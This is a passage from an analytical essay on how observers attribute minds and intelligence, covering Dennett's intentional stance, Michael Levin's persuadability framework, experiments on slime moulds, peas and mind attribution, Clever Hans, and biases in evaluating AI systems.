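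McCarthy thought that beliefs were more useful for describing thermostats in general than for understanding a single one. Thermostats measure temperature in various ways but all fit the same three beliefs, much as many different movements count as ordering shares. Talk of beliefs can also help with repairs. When McCarthy's house was too hot upstairs, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there, or whether the furnace's thermostat was mistaken about the water. It turned out that a stuck valve had kept a controller from shutting off the hot water. A child who learns that a candle held under the thermostat will "fool it" can also correctly predict that the furnace will go off.

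These examples show that talk of beliefs can be useful, which Searle never denied. They don't show that it is literally true, since a plumber could have found the stuck valve by thinking about sensors and signals. The thermostat also probably doesn't meet McCarthy's own condition. If we hear that Ella believes the room is too cold, we learn that she may put on a jumper, shut the window or complain to the landlord, but from the same claim about the thermostat we learn only that it will signal to the furnace.

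Dennett replied that this was a difference of degree, with "no magic moment" in the series from a simple thermostat to us. A simple thermostat's states are hardly about heat, because the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank if connected to different parts. But suppose engineers give it an eye that can spot people shivering, enough geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is probably cold, and the ability to choose and buy its own fuel. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs the device could do, until it becomes hard to interpret its states as being about anything except heat in its building.

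Dennett later argued in the essay "Evolution, Error and Intentionality" that human thoughts don't have the underived meaning Searle claimed for them either. McCarthy (1986) wrote to tell him that he had "really fathomed" their disagreement with Searle.

Dennett answers the worry about hurricanes well. Anyone can treat a hurricane as wanting to reach Florida, but forecasters who use physics will predict its path better, whatever an observer decides. His argument that there is no magic moment at which a system starts to have beliefs is weaker. There is no exact moment when stubble becomes a beard, yet a clean-shaven man has no beard. In the same way, a thermostat could have no beliefs at all. Dennett's reply also leaves open the possibility that belief requires the right kind of mechanism as well as the right pattern of behaviour. Anyone unwilling to credit Block's look-up machine with a mind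 will think that it does.

### How much is up to the observer

In 1971 Dennett wrote that a thing is an intentional system "only in relation to the strategies" of someone trying to explain and predict it. By 1981 he was stressing that the success of those strategies is objective, and in 1991 he declined to say whether his view was a kind of realism. Millhouse (2021) still finds it unclear how far the view is committed to realism.

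Dennett's view is best understood as a mixture that is mostly evidential. Someone who can't see the bars at an error rate of 10% has missed something, and so have the Martians. A pattern isn't enough for belief, since the history of a lectern that never moves is also easy to compress. But we can test whether a description in terms of goals is shorter than any other that predicts as much. For the lectern, "it stays put" is shorter. For the thermostat, a rule with two temperatures in it is about as short as a description in terms of beliefs. For a good chess program, it's hard to think of another description as short as "it is trying to win" that predicts nearly as much. This test goes a little beyond what Dennett said, but its result is the same for the Martians and for us.

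Millhouse proposes a related test based on how difficult it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as containing a pattern. If the pattern is really there, a short program should be able to do the interpreting. The test would rule out the claim that a stone is playing chess if translating its vibrations into moves required an enormous codebook, because all the chess would be in the codebook.

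The relational part of Dennett's view concerns rival accounts that do equally well. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared such accounts to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett rejected the comparison because Brown and Jones make different predictions, whereas two thermometers with different scales don't. No formula converts Brown's account of Ella into Jones's in the way that formulas convert Fahrenheit into Celsius or velocities between frames. Dennett therefore also gave up the convertibility that makes relativity to a frame so orderly in physics.

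Dennett thought that radically different but equally good interpretations were a negligible problem in practice for systems as complex as people. McCarthy compared ascribing beliefs to solving a cryptogram, which almost never has two different solutions unless the message is very short. A thermostat is like a message of three or four letters, so one observer can read it as being about heat and another as being about the level of water in a tank. Forty years of Ella's behaviour is like a much longer message, so it is much less likely to support two such different readings.

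## Levin's argument from persuadability

Dennett asked how well an observer can predict a system by treating it as having a mind. Michael Levin also asks how easily the observer can change what the system does. His laboratory at Tufts University tries to get cells to regrow limbs and repair organs, so he cares whether cells can be trained, like dogs, or can be changed only by altering their parts, like clocks.

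Levin set out his framework, "Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere" (TAME), in 2022. He wanted it to cover animals, single cells, robots and mixtures of these that nobody has built yet. He therefore defines intelligence as competence at navigating a space of possibilities towards its better parts, a definition that does not require a brain.

The space can be physical, like a room, or abstract. A cell can turn thousands of genes up or down, and each combination of settings is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. When the cell changes these settings, it moves through this space, much as a rat moves through a maze. A growing embryo moves through a space of possible body shapes.

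In any of these spaces, a system's direct route to its goal may be blocked. Levin gives the example of a dog whose goal is on the other side of a fence. The dog will get stuck at the fence if it only ever moves closer to the goal, but it can walk round the end if it is willing to move away for a while. An experimenter can measure how far a system will move away from its goal, and Levin takes this as a sign of its patience or foresight.

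### From clocks to people

Levin proposes testing how capable a system is by trying different ways of changing its behaviour. For each method, the observer compares the prediction and control she gains with the effort and knowledge she puts in. Levin gives no units for either, so the comparison ranks methods but doesn't produce a score. He calls the resulting scale an axis of *persuadability* and picks out four points on it.

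The first is a mechanical clock. Nobody can reward a clock for keeping good time, so the only way to change what it does is to alter its parts. To make a pendulum clock run slower, someone has to know enough about clocks to lengthen the pendulum.

The next example is a thermostat, or any other simple circuit that holds something steady at a stored value, called the *setpoint*. The experimenter has to know how to read and change the setpoint, but not how the system will reach it. Kempton's informant Bill could heat his house to 20 °C even though he was wrong about how the furnace worked.

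With an animal that can learn, the experimenter doesn't have to find a setpoint either. Levin's example is teaching a pigeon to tell videos of dancing from videos of martial arts. Someone who tried to do this by controlling the pigeon's brain directly would have to read its neural activity, work out which kind of video it was watching, and control other neurons to make it walk to a button and press it. Levin doesn't expect anyone to manage this in our lifetimes. A trainer can get the same result with rewards, because the pigeon makes the necessary changes to its own brain.

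A person is at the far end of the scale and may change their plans or values after hearing a good argument. Levin doesn't spell out what the experimenter needs to know to persuade them, but presumably she needs to know a language they understand and which reasons they will accept. She doesn't need to know anything about their neurons.

The experimenter therefore needs to know less about a system's parts as she moves along the scale, but she may need to know more about other things. Someone who wants to talk a friend out of a bad investment, for example, has to know what the friend already believes, which is a kind of knowledge a clockmaker doesn't need. Levin counts the knowledge an intervention requires as part of its effort, and it isn't obvious how to weigh knowledge of a mechanism against knowledge of a person's beliefs.

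An observer can place a system too high or too low on Levin's scale. If she puts a thermostat too near the human end, she will credit it with hopes and dreams that don't help her control it. She may also put a pigeon too near the clock end and spend her career studying its neurons when she could have trained it. Biologists have traditionally worried more about the first mistake. Levin thinks the second is also very serious, because people don't try to train something they have classified as a mechanism. He doesn't attribute minds to everything, though. A thermos flask keeps hot drinks hot and cold drinks cold, but he doesn't say that it knows which to do, because no theory of what a thermos knows has improved on the thermodynamic explanation.

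### Debts to Dennett and cybernetics

Levin calls his approach a variant of Dennett's intentional stance, and the two co-wrote an essay in 2020. Like Dennett, he thinks we should treat something as an agent if doing so works. He replaces Dennett's three stances with a continuous scale and relies more on intervention than Dennett does.

This last change is an improvement because the engineer, the cybernetician and the child all made the same prediction about the thermostat, so watching it couldn't resolve their disagreement. Levin and Resnik (2026), in *Mind Everywhere*, hold that nobody can establish a system's problem-solving abilities by observation alone. For instance, watching a salamander's limb grow won't show whether it is heading for a particular shape or following a fixed sequence of steps, but cutting it in different places will.

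Levin uses "goal" in a thin sense taken from cybernetics, in which even a thermostat has one. He calls simple circuits of this kind the "hydrogen atom" of goal-directed activity. Every adult grew gradually from a single cell, and he sees no point in that process at which real goals could have replaced apparent ones. Dennett said much the same about the series from thermostats to people. But stubble differs from a beard even though no sharp line separates them, and this objection applies to Levin as well as to Dennett.

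Levin then compares agents by the size of the largest goal they can work towards. A microbe's goals concern its immediate surroundings over a very short time. A rat can plan ahead a little, but it can't care about what will happen in the next town in two months. People can devote their lives to something that will happen after they die.

Levin draws on both cybernetics and the intentional stance, which suggest different roles for the observer. A cybernetic setpoint is part of the system, and anyone can read a thermostat's setpoint off its dial. The intentional stance, however, is one that an observer chooses to adopt. Levin's claims about observers sometimes follow the first model and sometimes the second.

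### The argument about observers

Levin's best-known statement about observers comes at the end of a table of principles in the 2022 paper, without a step-by-step argument. One can reconstruct the argument from the rest of his writing:

1. Intelligence is competence at reaching goals in some space of possibilities.
2. Neither a system's materials nor its origin shows how much of this competence it has. Only experiments can show that.
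3. To run such an experiment, an observer has to guess which space the system is moving through and what its goal is, then choose a way to intervene.
4. How well she does this depends on her senses, knowledge, tools and skill.
5. Her estimate therefore depends on her as well as on the system. In Levin's words, estimates of intelligence "say as much about the observer and their limitations" as about the system.

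The premises are plausible, and so far the argument needs only the evidential reading. Levin makes the same point in his remark about taking an IQ test ourselves, since he explains it by saying that intelligent behaviour is easy to miss.

The premises show that the observer affects the estimate, but not by how much, so they don't justify the words "as much". One could find out by asking ten biologists to score the same ten systems. If their scores for a single system varied about as much as one biologist's scores for different systems, Levin would be right. This probably wouldn't happen if the systems ranged from clocks to people, because nearly everyone would score the clock lowest, but it might well happen with ten kinds of cell.

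Levin also makes a stronger claim. He says that the correct level of agency for a system depends on which model gives the most efficient prediction and control, and that estimates of it are observer-dependent and not absolute. Reaching that conclusion takes two more steps:

6. The correct estimate of a system's intelligence is whichever one gives an observer the most efficient prediction and control.
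7. Different estimates may do this for different observers, so no single estimate is correct for everyone.

The argument moves from the evidential to the relational reading at step 6, where it turns from estimates of intelligence to what makes an estimate correct.

In Levin Lab's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Levin makes the same move within two sentences. He warns that observers can easily underestimate a system's competency if they don't know how to prompt it, then says that competency has no "unique, objective, correct value". But to underestimate something is to put it below its correct value. The passenger who says she isn't moving relative to her seat hasn't underestimated her speed. If competency were relative to observers in the same way, a biologist who found little of it in a cell because she had poor tools wouldn't have underestimated it either.

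Levin's example fits the evidential reading better. One genetic trigger makes frog embryos grow extra eyes only in one region near the front, while electrical triggers can produce eyes almost anywhere, even in the gut. The natural conclusion is that gut tissue could make an eye all along, but biologists hadn't known how to trigger this.

Step 6 also has the odd consequence that a pigeon's classification depends on which tools are available. Suppose someone invents a machine that can rewire a pigeon's brain in a minute. If training takes a week, rewiring is now the more efficient method, so the pigeon belongs next to the clock, even though it learns as well as it did before. Levin could avoid this by asking which methods work on a system at all, not which works best. The pigeon would then count as trainable whatever else people could do to it, just as sugar is soluble even though it can also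 be crushed.

Levin could also measure effort in a way that doesn't depend on who is making it. Levin and Resnik suggest something like this when they point out how little information some effective triggers contain, such as a 24-hour treatment that set off a year and a half of leg regrowth in frogs. The amount of information in a trigger doesn't depend on how difficult someone finds it to use.

Competence still depends on the choice of space and goal. Levin says in the FAQ that terms like "agency" are relative to a reference frame, by which he means a problem space. A chess program is very competent in the space of chess positions but useless in a kitchen. Competence is therefore relative to a problem, but two observers who set the same problem should get the same answer. *Cognition all the way down 2.0* (Chis-Ciure and Levin, 2025) defines biological intelligence as the efficiency of a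 search through such a space. If an animal finds food in 10 moves where random wandering would take 1,000, it is a hundred times as efficient as random wandering, and observers who count the moves will get the same ratio.

### Cognitive terms as protocols

Levin went further in a 2025 essay for *Noema*, *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*. He thinks there is no single accurate picture of whether living things are machines, although people who argue about it assume that one side has it. An orthopaedic surgeon should see the body as a machine and a psychotherapist shouldn't, and neither is exclusively right. He says that each cognitive or mechanical term is "a statement of a proposed protocol for effectively interacting with the system", not a claim about what the system is.

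On this view, to say that cells have a goal is to recommend something like changing their setpoint and leaving the details to them. Levin denies that this lets people say whatever they like, because some protocols work and others, such as training a clock, fail when tried.

The protocol claim explains well why the surgeon and the psychotherapist don't contradict each other. It is less convincing as an account of what cognitive terms mean, because someone who says that a tyrannosaur wanted to eat isn't proposing a way to interact with it.

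A protocol also usually works for a reason. "Boil it for ten minutes" works on eggs but not on stones because egg white contains proteins that set when heated, even though the instruction doesn't describe what an egg is. Similarly, training works on pigeons but not on clocks because pigeons change what they do in response to what happened last time. A successful protocol is therefore evidence about what a system is, or at least about what it can do.

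Levin often writes as though he agrees. In the same essay, he says he takes the existence of goals, preferences and memories in cells so seriously that he has staked his whole laboratory career on it. Levin and Resnik say that if the tools of behavioural science lead to fruitful research on a system, scientists should consider it a "bona fide" subject of that science.

Most of this is consistent with the protocol claim. Where a system lies on the scale can be an empirical question even if the answer is relative. The quickest way to the station depends on whether someone has a bicycle, but anyone can find it by timing the options. Levin and Resnik also say that a goal exists whenever the tools of goal-based science give good prediction and control. If that is enough for a goal to exist, and the tools work on cells, then cells really have goals.

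Levin doesn't always apply this standard strictly. In the FAQ, he says that even a bowling ball has a tiny goal, because someone who builds a roller coaster has to get the car up the hill but can trust it to come down by itself. By the standard he applied to the thermos, the ball should have no goal, since no theory of its goals improves on the law of gravity. Levin and Resnik are stricter and count a thermostat, but not a lump of granite, as slightly intelligent, because granite lacks the persistence and flexibility they require.

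The protocol claim is hardest to reconcile with Levin's complaint that people are blind to unfamiliar minds. He compares us to people before the theory of electromagnetism, who knew only a few parts of an enormous spectrum. Radio waves existed long before anyone had a protocol for dealing with them. If unfamiliar minds are like radio waves, they too exist before anyone knows how to interact with them.

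### Platonic patterns

The philosopher Matthew Segall discussed these ideas with Levin and wrote about them in *Some Philosophical Implications of Michael Levin's New Paradigm Biology* (2024). He described Levin's position as a "self-acknowledged instrumentalism" with a "missing metaphysics". Instrumentalists treat theories as tools for getting results, not as descriptions of what exists. Segall thought Levin was entertaining panpsychism, the view that mind is present throughout nature, but only in the instrumentalist sense that an experimenter may as well attribute a mind to something if doing so helps. The biologist Johannes Jaeger, by contrast, thinks Levin's work already assumes a particular metaphysics.

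Segall's description fits the *Noema* essay well, but Levin began to supply his own metaphysics in the preprint *Ingressing Minds* (2025). He starts from mathematical Platonism, the view that mathematicians discover truths that exist independently of them and of the physical world. In conversation with Segall, he had imagined evolution searching for a particular triangle. Once it has found two of the angles, it doesn't need to search for the third, because the angles of a triangle always add up to 180 degrees. Levin proposes that the space of mathematical truths also contains more active patterns, including goals and kinds of minds, and that these patterns act in the world through bodies and machines. In *A Dialogue with Michael Levin*, Segall tried to translate the proposal into the terms of the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, whose work he had earlier recommended to fill the gap.

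In a blog post, *A Platonic Space background for questions in consciousness*, Levin writes that "we are the patterns" and accepts that his model is dualist. This is a claim about what we are, which people should stop making according to the *Noema* essay. It also supplies the fact that the evidential reading needs, because if a pattern with its own goals acts through a group of cells, a biologist who treats the cells as clockwork has missed something that was there.

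Levin could reply that Platonic space is one more metaphor to be judged by its results, since in the FAQ he calls all scientific concepts metaphors. This reply fits his plan to compare the effort that goes into making something with the form and behaviour that result, to measure what the space contributes without added effort. By his own standard, however, the hypothesis has to lead to discoveries that its rivals don't. The triangle example doesn't show that it can, because the third angle would be the same whether or not mathematical truths existed in a realm of their own.

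The observer still has a role in the post, through Levin's account of causation. He prefers to define causation by explanation, so that A causes B if A is the most insightful explanation of why B happened and not something else. He admits that this definition is relative to an observer and considers that an advantage. It implies that whether a Platonic pattern shaped an embryo depends partly on who wants the explanation. He adds a more familiar test, on which A causes B if changing A would have changed B, and says that the patterns pass both. But he also says that no change to the constants of physics could alter the truths of mathematics, and it is hard to see how anyone could change such a truth to find out what difference it makes.

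Levin doesn't seem to have settled on one position. In the 2026 paper, he and Resnik call their claim pragmatist, assume no dualism and reject panpsychism. In the post, however, he defends a dualist model and says he thinks consciousness "goes all the way down". Resnik's involvement may explain some of the difference. Biologists don't need him to settle the question, since he wrote in 2022 that they could explore his hypotheses about cells without accepting that there are minds everywhere.

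## Recognising intelligence unlike our own

If people overlook minds in unfamiliar places, as Levin says, psychologists should be able to observe this. Levin says we easily recognise intelligence in medium-sized objects moving at medium speeds through three-dimensional space. The best-known experiments suggest that a thing's speed affects how much of a mind people think it has. They concern only speed, so they can't show whether we also overlook minds in things that are tiny or that move through a space of chemical states.

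### Speed and the attribution of mind

Morewedge, Preston and Wegner (2007), in *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind*, asked 240 people to mark a 115-millimetre line to show how fast various animals, plants and rocks move, and another to show how much each appears to have a mind. Mind ratings averaged 108 for humans, 32 for Venus flytraps, 11 for sunflowers and 6 for rocks. People tended to see less mind in things whose speed was further from a human's, whether slower or faster, with average correlations of −0.50, −0.44 and −0.63 in the three groups tested. The weight of an animal's brain didn't predict its mind rating.

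A sloth differs from a dog in more than speed, so Morewedge and colleagues then compared the same things moving at different speeds. They showed 63 students films of robots, moving shapes and toys, and the students attributed the most mind to those moving at about a human pace. Another 49 students watched pedestrians in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They rated people who walked at an average pace higher on intelligence, competence and having a mind than people who walked at roughly half or one and a half times that pace.

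In the last experiment, 94 students watched a cartoon of a purple blob oozing down a street and eating a stop sign, a car and a bicycle. The blob always moved at the same speed, but the people behind it moved at the blob's pace, much faster or much slower. Students saw more mind in the blob when the people kept pace with it. This is the cleanest of the four experiments because nothing about the blob changed, but its result is the weakest. The effect explained only about 4% of the variation in the ratings and was borderline statistically significant.

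One of the three psychologists later doubted that the effect on pedestrians came mainly from seeing more of a mind in them. Hernandez, Preston and Hepler (2014), in *Timescale Halo*, showed 96 students the same kind of film and asked about bad traits as well as good ones. If walking at a normal pace makes someone seem to have more of a mind, it should make them seem more scheming as well as more creative, because scheming takes thought. But average walkers scored higher on good traits and lower on bad ones. In a pilot study with 51 students, ratings of how conscious the walkers were hardly changed with speed (5.16 out of 7 for the slow, 5.24 for the average and 5.22 for the fast). The students seem simply to have liked people who walked normally. Hernandez and colleagues tested only human walkers, though, so their explanation may not extend to robots or the blob.

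These experiments support Levin only indirectly. A cartoon blob has no mind, so the students who saw the most mind in it were the most mistaken, and a human pace led them to see too much. Levin needs evidence that we underrate things with real abilities because they are slow. Morewedge and colleagues suggest that plants in a time-lapse film might seem to want sunlight. Such a film would remove one reason for overlooking plants, but viewers might also see wants in a speeded-up glacier. Finding out whether a slow thing can do anything clever requires testing it at its own pace.

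### Slime moulds on bridges

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a good candidate for an intelligence unlike our own. It is a single cell with many nuclei and can cover several square metres. It crawls at no more than a few centimetres an hour, so someone who watched one for five minutes would see almost nothing happen.

Boisseau, Vogel and Dussutour (2016), in *Habituation in non-neural organisms*, photographed slime moulds every five minutes for nine days to test whether the organisms could habituate. Habituation is one of the simplest forms of learning, in which an organism gradually stops responding to a repeated stimulus that doesn't matter, as people do when they stop noticing a ticking clock.

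Every day for five days, each slime mould had to cross a jelly bridge 13 millimetres long to reach oats. Some bridges were plain, and others contained quinine or caffeine, which slime moulds avoid. On the first day, slime moulds with a plain bridge took about an hour to enter it and another hour to cross. Those with a quinine bridge took two and a half hours to enter it and another four to cross, using a very narrow tendril. Over the next few days, the quinine group entered sooner, spread out more and eventually crossed about twice as fast.

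The slime moulds might have avoided the chemicals less because they were worn out or had lost their sense of taste. To test this, Boisseau and colleagues switched the two chemicals on the sixth day. Slime moulds used to quinine avoided caffeine as strongly as untrained ones did, and those used to caffeine likewise avoided quinine. After two days of plain bridges, the quinine group avoided quinine as much as on the first day, while the caffeine group's avoidance of caffeine had only partly returned.

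The dispute is over how to interpret this, because a later study involving one of the same researchers found a very simple mechanism. For *Memory inception and preservation in slime moulds* (2019), Boussard, Delescluse and colleagues fed slime moulds salty oats for six days, until they stopped avoiding salt. By then they contained about ten times as much sodium as untrained ones, and those with the most sodium avoided salt least. When they went back to plain oats, they got rid of most of the sodium. The team also put drops of salt water on untrained slime moulds, which absorbed them within two hours. In a salty dish, these slime moulds were as slow as the others to start exploring, but then spread faster.

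Every memory has some physical basis, so finding stored sodium in the slime mould doesn't in itself show that it doesn't learn. The sodium depends on what happened to the slime mould earlier and affects what it does now. It lasted through a month in which the slime moulds dried out and lay dormant. *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of research on this species, also reports that the learned response survives when a trained slime mould fuses with a genetically identical one.

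The mechanism does limit what we should infer. The slime mould remembers a chemical by storing the chemical itself, so the mechanism could work only for chemicals it absorbs. Boussard and colleagues don't know whether it explains the results with quinine and caffeine, and they say that getting used to light or heat would need some other mechanism. An experiment with light would therefore be a better test of whether slime moulds have a general ability to learn than another one with salt. In *Mathematical modeling for a primitive form of habituation in an amoeba*, Nishi, Tero and colleagues (2026) use the label "a primitive form of habituation", which is suitably modest for what slime moulds have done so far.

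Other biologists claim much more for single cells. Westerhoff, Brooks and colleagues (2014), in *Macromolecular networks and intelligence in microorganisms*, propose that if we left words like "human" and "brain" out of the definition of intelligence, every form of life would show at least some characteristics of intelligence. They also doubt that the human brain can recognise every form of intelligence unlike its own. Both claims may be true, but Westerhoff and colleagues decline to define intelligence, so it's hard to say what would count as overlooking it in a microbe or seeing it where it isn't.

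### Peas, flatworms and sorted numbers

The evidence for learning in plants is weaker. In *Learning by association in plants* (2016), Monica Gagliano and colleagues put pea seedlings at the bottom of Y-shaped mazes. For three days, a fan blew from one arm before a light came on, in the same arm for some seedlings and in the opposite arm for others. The researchers then ran the fan without the light. Most of the trained seedlings grew into the arm where the light would have been, given the fan's position, as if they had learned to associate the two.

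Kasey Markel repeated the experiment in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants* (2020), with more plants and with scorers who didn't know how each plant had been trained. The fan made no detectable difference. Gagliano and colleagues replied that Markel's procedure was unsuitable for testing this kind of learning.

Prejudice against plants can't explain why Markel's peas didn't respond to the fan, though it might explain why biologists were slow to believe the first result. Gagliano and colleagues may be right that Markel's conditions were wrong. If so, reproducing the original result in a third laboratory under the original conditions would help their case much more than any argument about observers' limitations.

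Fields and Levin (2022), in *Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces as an Invariant for Analyzing Cognition*, describe what happens to planarian flatworms in a solution of barium, which blocks the channels that carry potassium through cell membranes. The worms' heads quickly degenerate, and then the tails grow new heads that barium doesn't harm. The new heads differ from ordinary ones in the activity of only a handful of genes. How the worms arrive at these changes is an open question. Planarians don't meet barium in the wild, so evolution hasn't prepared them for it specifically, and they don't have time to try every combination of gene activity.

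Fields and Levin say that nobody knows how the cells do it. One possibility they suggest is that the cells detect only a change in voltage and respond as they would to any other cause of it. That would still be useful but much less surprising, just as a smoke alarm can detect burning plastic even if its inventor was thinking of wood. Fields and Levin still say the response can be seen as a very primitive form of metacognition. The word usually means thinking about one's own thinking, but they use it to mean higher-level processing that controls a lower-level process. By that standard, a timer that turns the thermostat down at night also comes close to metacognition.

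Levin's boldest example is a computer program rather than a living thing. In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis* (2024), Taining Zhang, Adam Goldstein and Levin studied simple procedures for putting a list of numbers in order. Normally a single program moves all the numbers. Here each number followed the rules for itself, comparing itself with other numbers and swapping places with them. The researchers also "froze" some numbers so that they didn't move when they should have. They reported that sorting still worked well, and that the lists showed "delayed gratification", sometimes becoming less sorted before becoming more sorted.

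They measured delayed gratification by comparing how much a list's order improved after a setback with how much it had worsened during it. Order here meant roughly how many numbers were correctly placed relative to their neighbours. A list of four numbers, in which neighbours swap places whenever the larger one is on the left, is enough to show how this works.

| List | Neighbouring pairs in the right order (out of 3) | All pairs in the wrong order (out of 6) |
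|---|---|---|
| 3 4 1 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 1 4 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 3 4 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 3 2 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 2 3 4 | 3 | 0 |

The list's delayed gratification is 2 if we count only neighbouring pairs in the wrong order, because the list gets worse by one at the first swap and then improves by two. If we count every pair in the wrong order, the list improves at every step, so there is no setback to measure.

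A child who delays gratification leaves one marshmallow on the plate to get two later. The list allowed no such choice, because 4 and 1 were the only neighbours that could swap. Zhang, Goldstein and Levin did find that the measure rose with the number of frozen numbers in two of their three procedures, which is not obvious from the rules. But more obstacles can cause more detours without any patience. Evidence of patience would require a list that could have made a swap with an immediate benefit but instead made one whose benefit came later.

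### Clever Hans and Morgan's canon

The standard cautionary example of overestimating intelligence is a horse called Hans. In Berlin in the early 1900s, a retired schoolteacher named Wilhelm von Osten taught Hans to answer questions by tapping a hoof. Hans seemed able to add, tell the time and spell, even when von Osten was away. A committee that investigated in 1904 found no trickery.

The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied whether the questioner knew the answer. Hans was nearly always right when the questioner knew it and nearly always wrong when nobody present did. He also failed when he couldn't see the questioner. Pfungst discovered that people unknowingly leaned forward slightly after asking a question and raised their heads a tiny amount when Hans reached the right number of taps, which was his cue to stop. Pfungst later took the horse's part and found that he could "answer" questions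 by watching people's heads.

Von Osten credited Hans with arithmetic that the horse couldn't do and overlooked a remarkable talent for reading movements that the committee had also missed. Varying what the questioner knew revealed both mistakes, so the same experiment can correct overestimates and underestimates of ability.

In 1894 the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed the rule known as Morgan's canon, which says that we shouldn't explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if we can explain it by a lower one. Morgan's dog Tony could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. A passer-by might have thought that Tony understood latches, but Morgan had watched him put his head through the railings in various places until he lifted the latch by accident. Tony took weeks to learn to do it promptly.

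Fields and Levin reject the canon because it requires scientists to err on the side of attributing too little agency, which they call "a kind of scientific mind blindness". They want observers to propose various problems that a system might be solving, and how competently it might solve them, without favouring low competence in advance.

A scientist who never considers a higher explanation will never test it. But Morgan's canon needn't stop anyone from considering one, because Morgan later added that it doesn't rule out a higher explanation if there is independent evidence for it. The canon also didn't settle the cases of Tony and Hans. Morgan knew how Tony opened the latch because he had watched the dog learn, and Pfungst knew about the questioners' head movements because he had done experiments. Someone applying the canon would have rightly doubted that Hans could do arithmetic, but wouldn't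 have known to look at the questioner's head.

### What each mistake costs

In *There's Plenty of Room Right Here*, Bongard and Levin (2023) similarly think that anything, including a living thing, counts as a computer in a given context to the degree that treating it as one gives an observer better prediction and control than rival metaphors do. Only experiments can show whether it does, so there is no reason to start with a bias against treating living things as computers. If that is right, attributing too much to a system should be no worse in general than attributing too little.

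Whether it is worse depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that a system has some ability, C1 the cost of attributing the ability falsely and C2 the cost of missing it. Someone who attributes the ability risks an expected cost of (1 − p) × C1, and someone who doesn't risks p × C2. The first is smaller when

p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

If missing an ability is as bad as wrongly attributing it, one should attribute the ability when it is more than 50% likely to be present. The threshold falls to 10% if a miss is nine times as bad as a false attribution, and rises to 90% if the reverse is true. A strict follower of Morgan's canon behaves roughly as if the threshold were 90%.

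How much evidence we should require before treating a system as intelligent depends on the consequences of being wrong, so no single rule fits every case. A biologist should need little evidence before trying to train cells, because she loses a month if they can't learn but may miss a treatment if she never tries. An examiner should need much stronger evidence before letting a horse mark arithmetic papers, because students could get the wrong marks.

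The threshold also depends on how the attribution will be used. Suppose that before 2016 a biologist thought there was a 5% chance that peas could learn about fans, and that an experiment like Gagliano's would detect real learning 80% of the time and give a false positive 5% of the time. Gagliano's positive result should have raised her estimate to about 46%, and Markel's failure to repeat it should have lowered it to about 15%. That is high enough to justify another experiment if missing real learning would be nine times as bad as running a wasted experiment, but far too low to state in a textbook that peas learn.

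This is a problem for Levin's suggestion that cognitive terms are proposed protocols for interacting with a system. If "peas can learn" just means "try training them", a 15% chance may be enough reason to say it. But most textbook readers would take it as a statement about peas, and would feel misled to learn that it was probably false. The stakes affect what the biologist should do, but not how likely it is that peas can learn.

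Bongard and Levin's even-handedness is therefore a good policy for choosing what to test, but it's less suitable for deciding what to announce, because someone who treats every 10% chance as good enough will be wrong about most of the least likely cases. A third option is usually available in practice, which is to withhold judgement and do another test, and this often does less harm than either mistake.

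People may also make both mistakes because some errors were more harmful to our ancestors than others. Morewedge and colleagues mention the strong evolutionary pressure to detect predators, enemies and mates. Mistaking a bear for a boulder is more dangerous than mistaking a boulder for a bear, so we would expect people to see bears that aren't there. Our ancestors had little use for noticing intelligence in their kidneys, because they could do nothing about it. This explanation is speculative, but it fits Levin's complaint better than a general reluctance to see minds would.

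### Testing artificial intelligence

People make both mistakes about artificial intelligence, often about the same system. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) distinguish familiar intelligence, which resembles that of typical humans, from strange intelligence, which combines abilities and failings in ways that humans don't. They expect AI to be strange. A strange system may do superhuman work and then make an error that almost no human would make.

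Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example is the adversarial image, a picture altered in ways people can't see so that an image-recognition program that classified the original correctly now gives an absurd answer. Critics have taken this to show that such programs never understood what they were classifying. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite work by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that the programs were responding consistently to features of the images that people don't notice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the errors to optical illusions, which nobody takes as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

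Hans, like the programs, got right answers from something that people hadn't noticed, and failed when it was missing or misleading. This shows that a baffling mistake may come from an ability the observer doesn't know about, and is unlikely to discover by calling the system stupid. It doesn't show that Hans understood addition or that the programs understand strawberries.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also warn against the opposite inference, from success on one task to general intelligence. A high score on an IQ test may go with wider abilities in humans, but it needn't in a machine. Since they object to conclusions drawn from one task or a few, evidence from a wider range of tasks can still count. A system that failed at most tasks in most environments would still have little general intelligence, however strange it was.

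In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe two ways in which testers can underrate a language model, a program trained to predict text. Testers may overlook an obstacle that is unrelated to the ability being tested but stops the model from showing it, as when a pupil fails an arithmetic test because she can't read the examiner's handwriting. They may also dismiss a successful method merely because humans don't use it. Millière and Rathkopf recommend combining behavioural tests with studies of the model's internal mechanisms.

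Andrew Lampinen gave an example of the first mistake in *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* (2022). Earlier researchers had found that models were worse than people at sentences with clauses inside other clauses, but only the people had received instructions and practice. When Lampinen gave large models a short prompt with examples, they did better than the people had.

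The second mistake is harder to identify, because a system's method sometimes does matter. A program that has memorised the answers to a test will fail on new questions, so marking it down isn't prejudice. Changing the questions shows the difference. If intelligence is defined as competence, an unfamiliar method that still works on new problems is no reason to deny that a system is intelligent.

Some tests may favour machines instead. In *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, Pothos and Widdows (2026) report that chatbots do extremely well on all existing tests of intelligence, and conclude that we should consider them intelligent for most practical purposes. But they explain that intelligence testing developed in cultures that prized written answers to questions set in advance. Chatbots are good at producing such answers. Pothos and Widdows also say that we wouldn't call a pigeon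 intelligent for finding its way home from 100 kilometres away, since pigeons can generally do that. Chatbots might have done less well on tests designed to suit pigeons.

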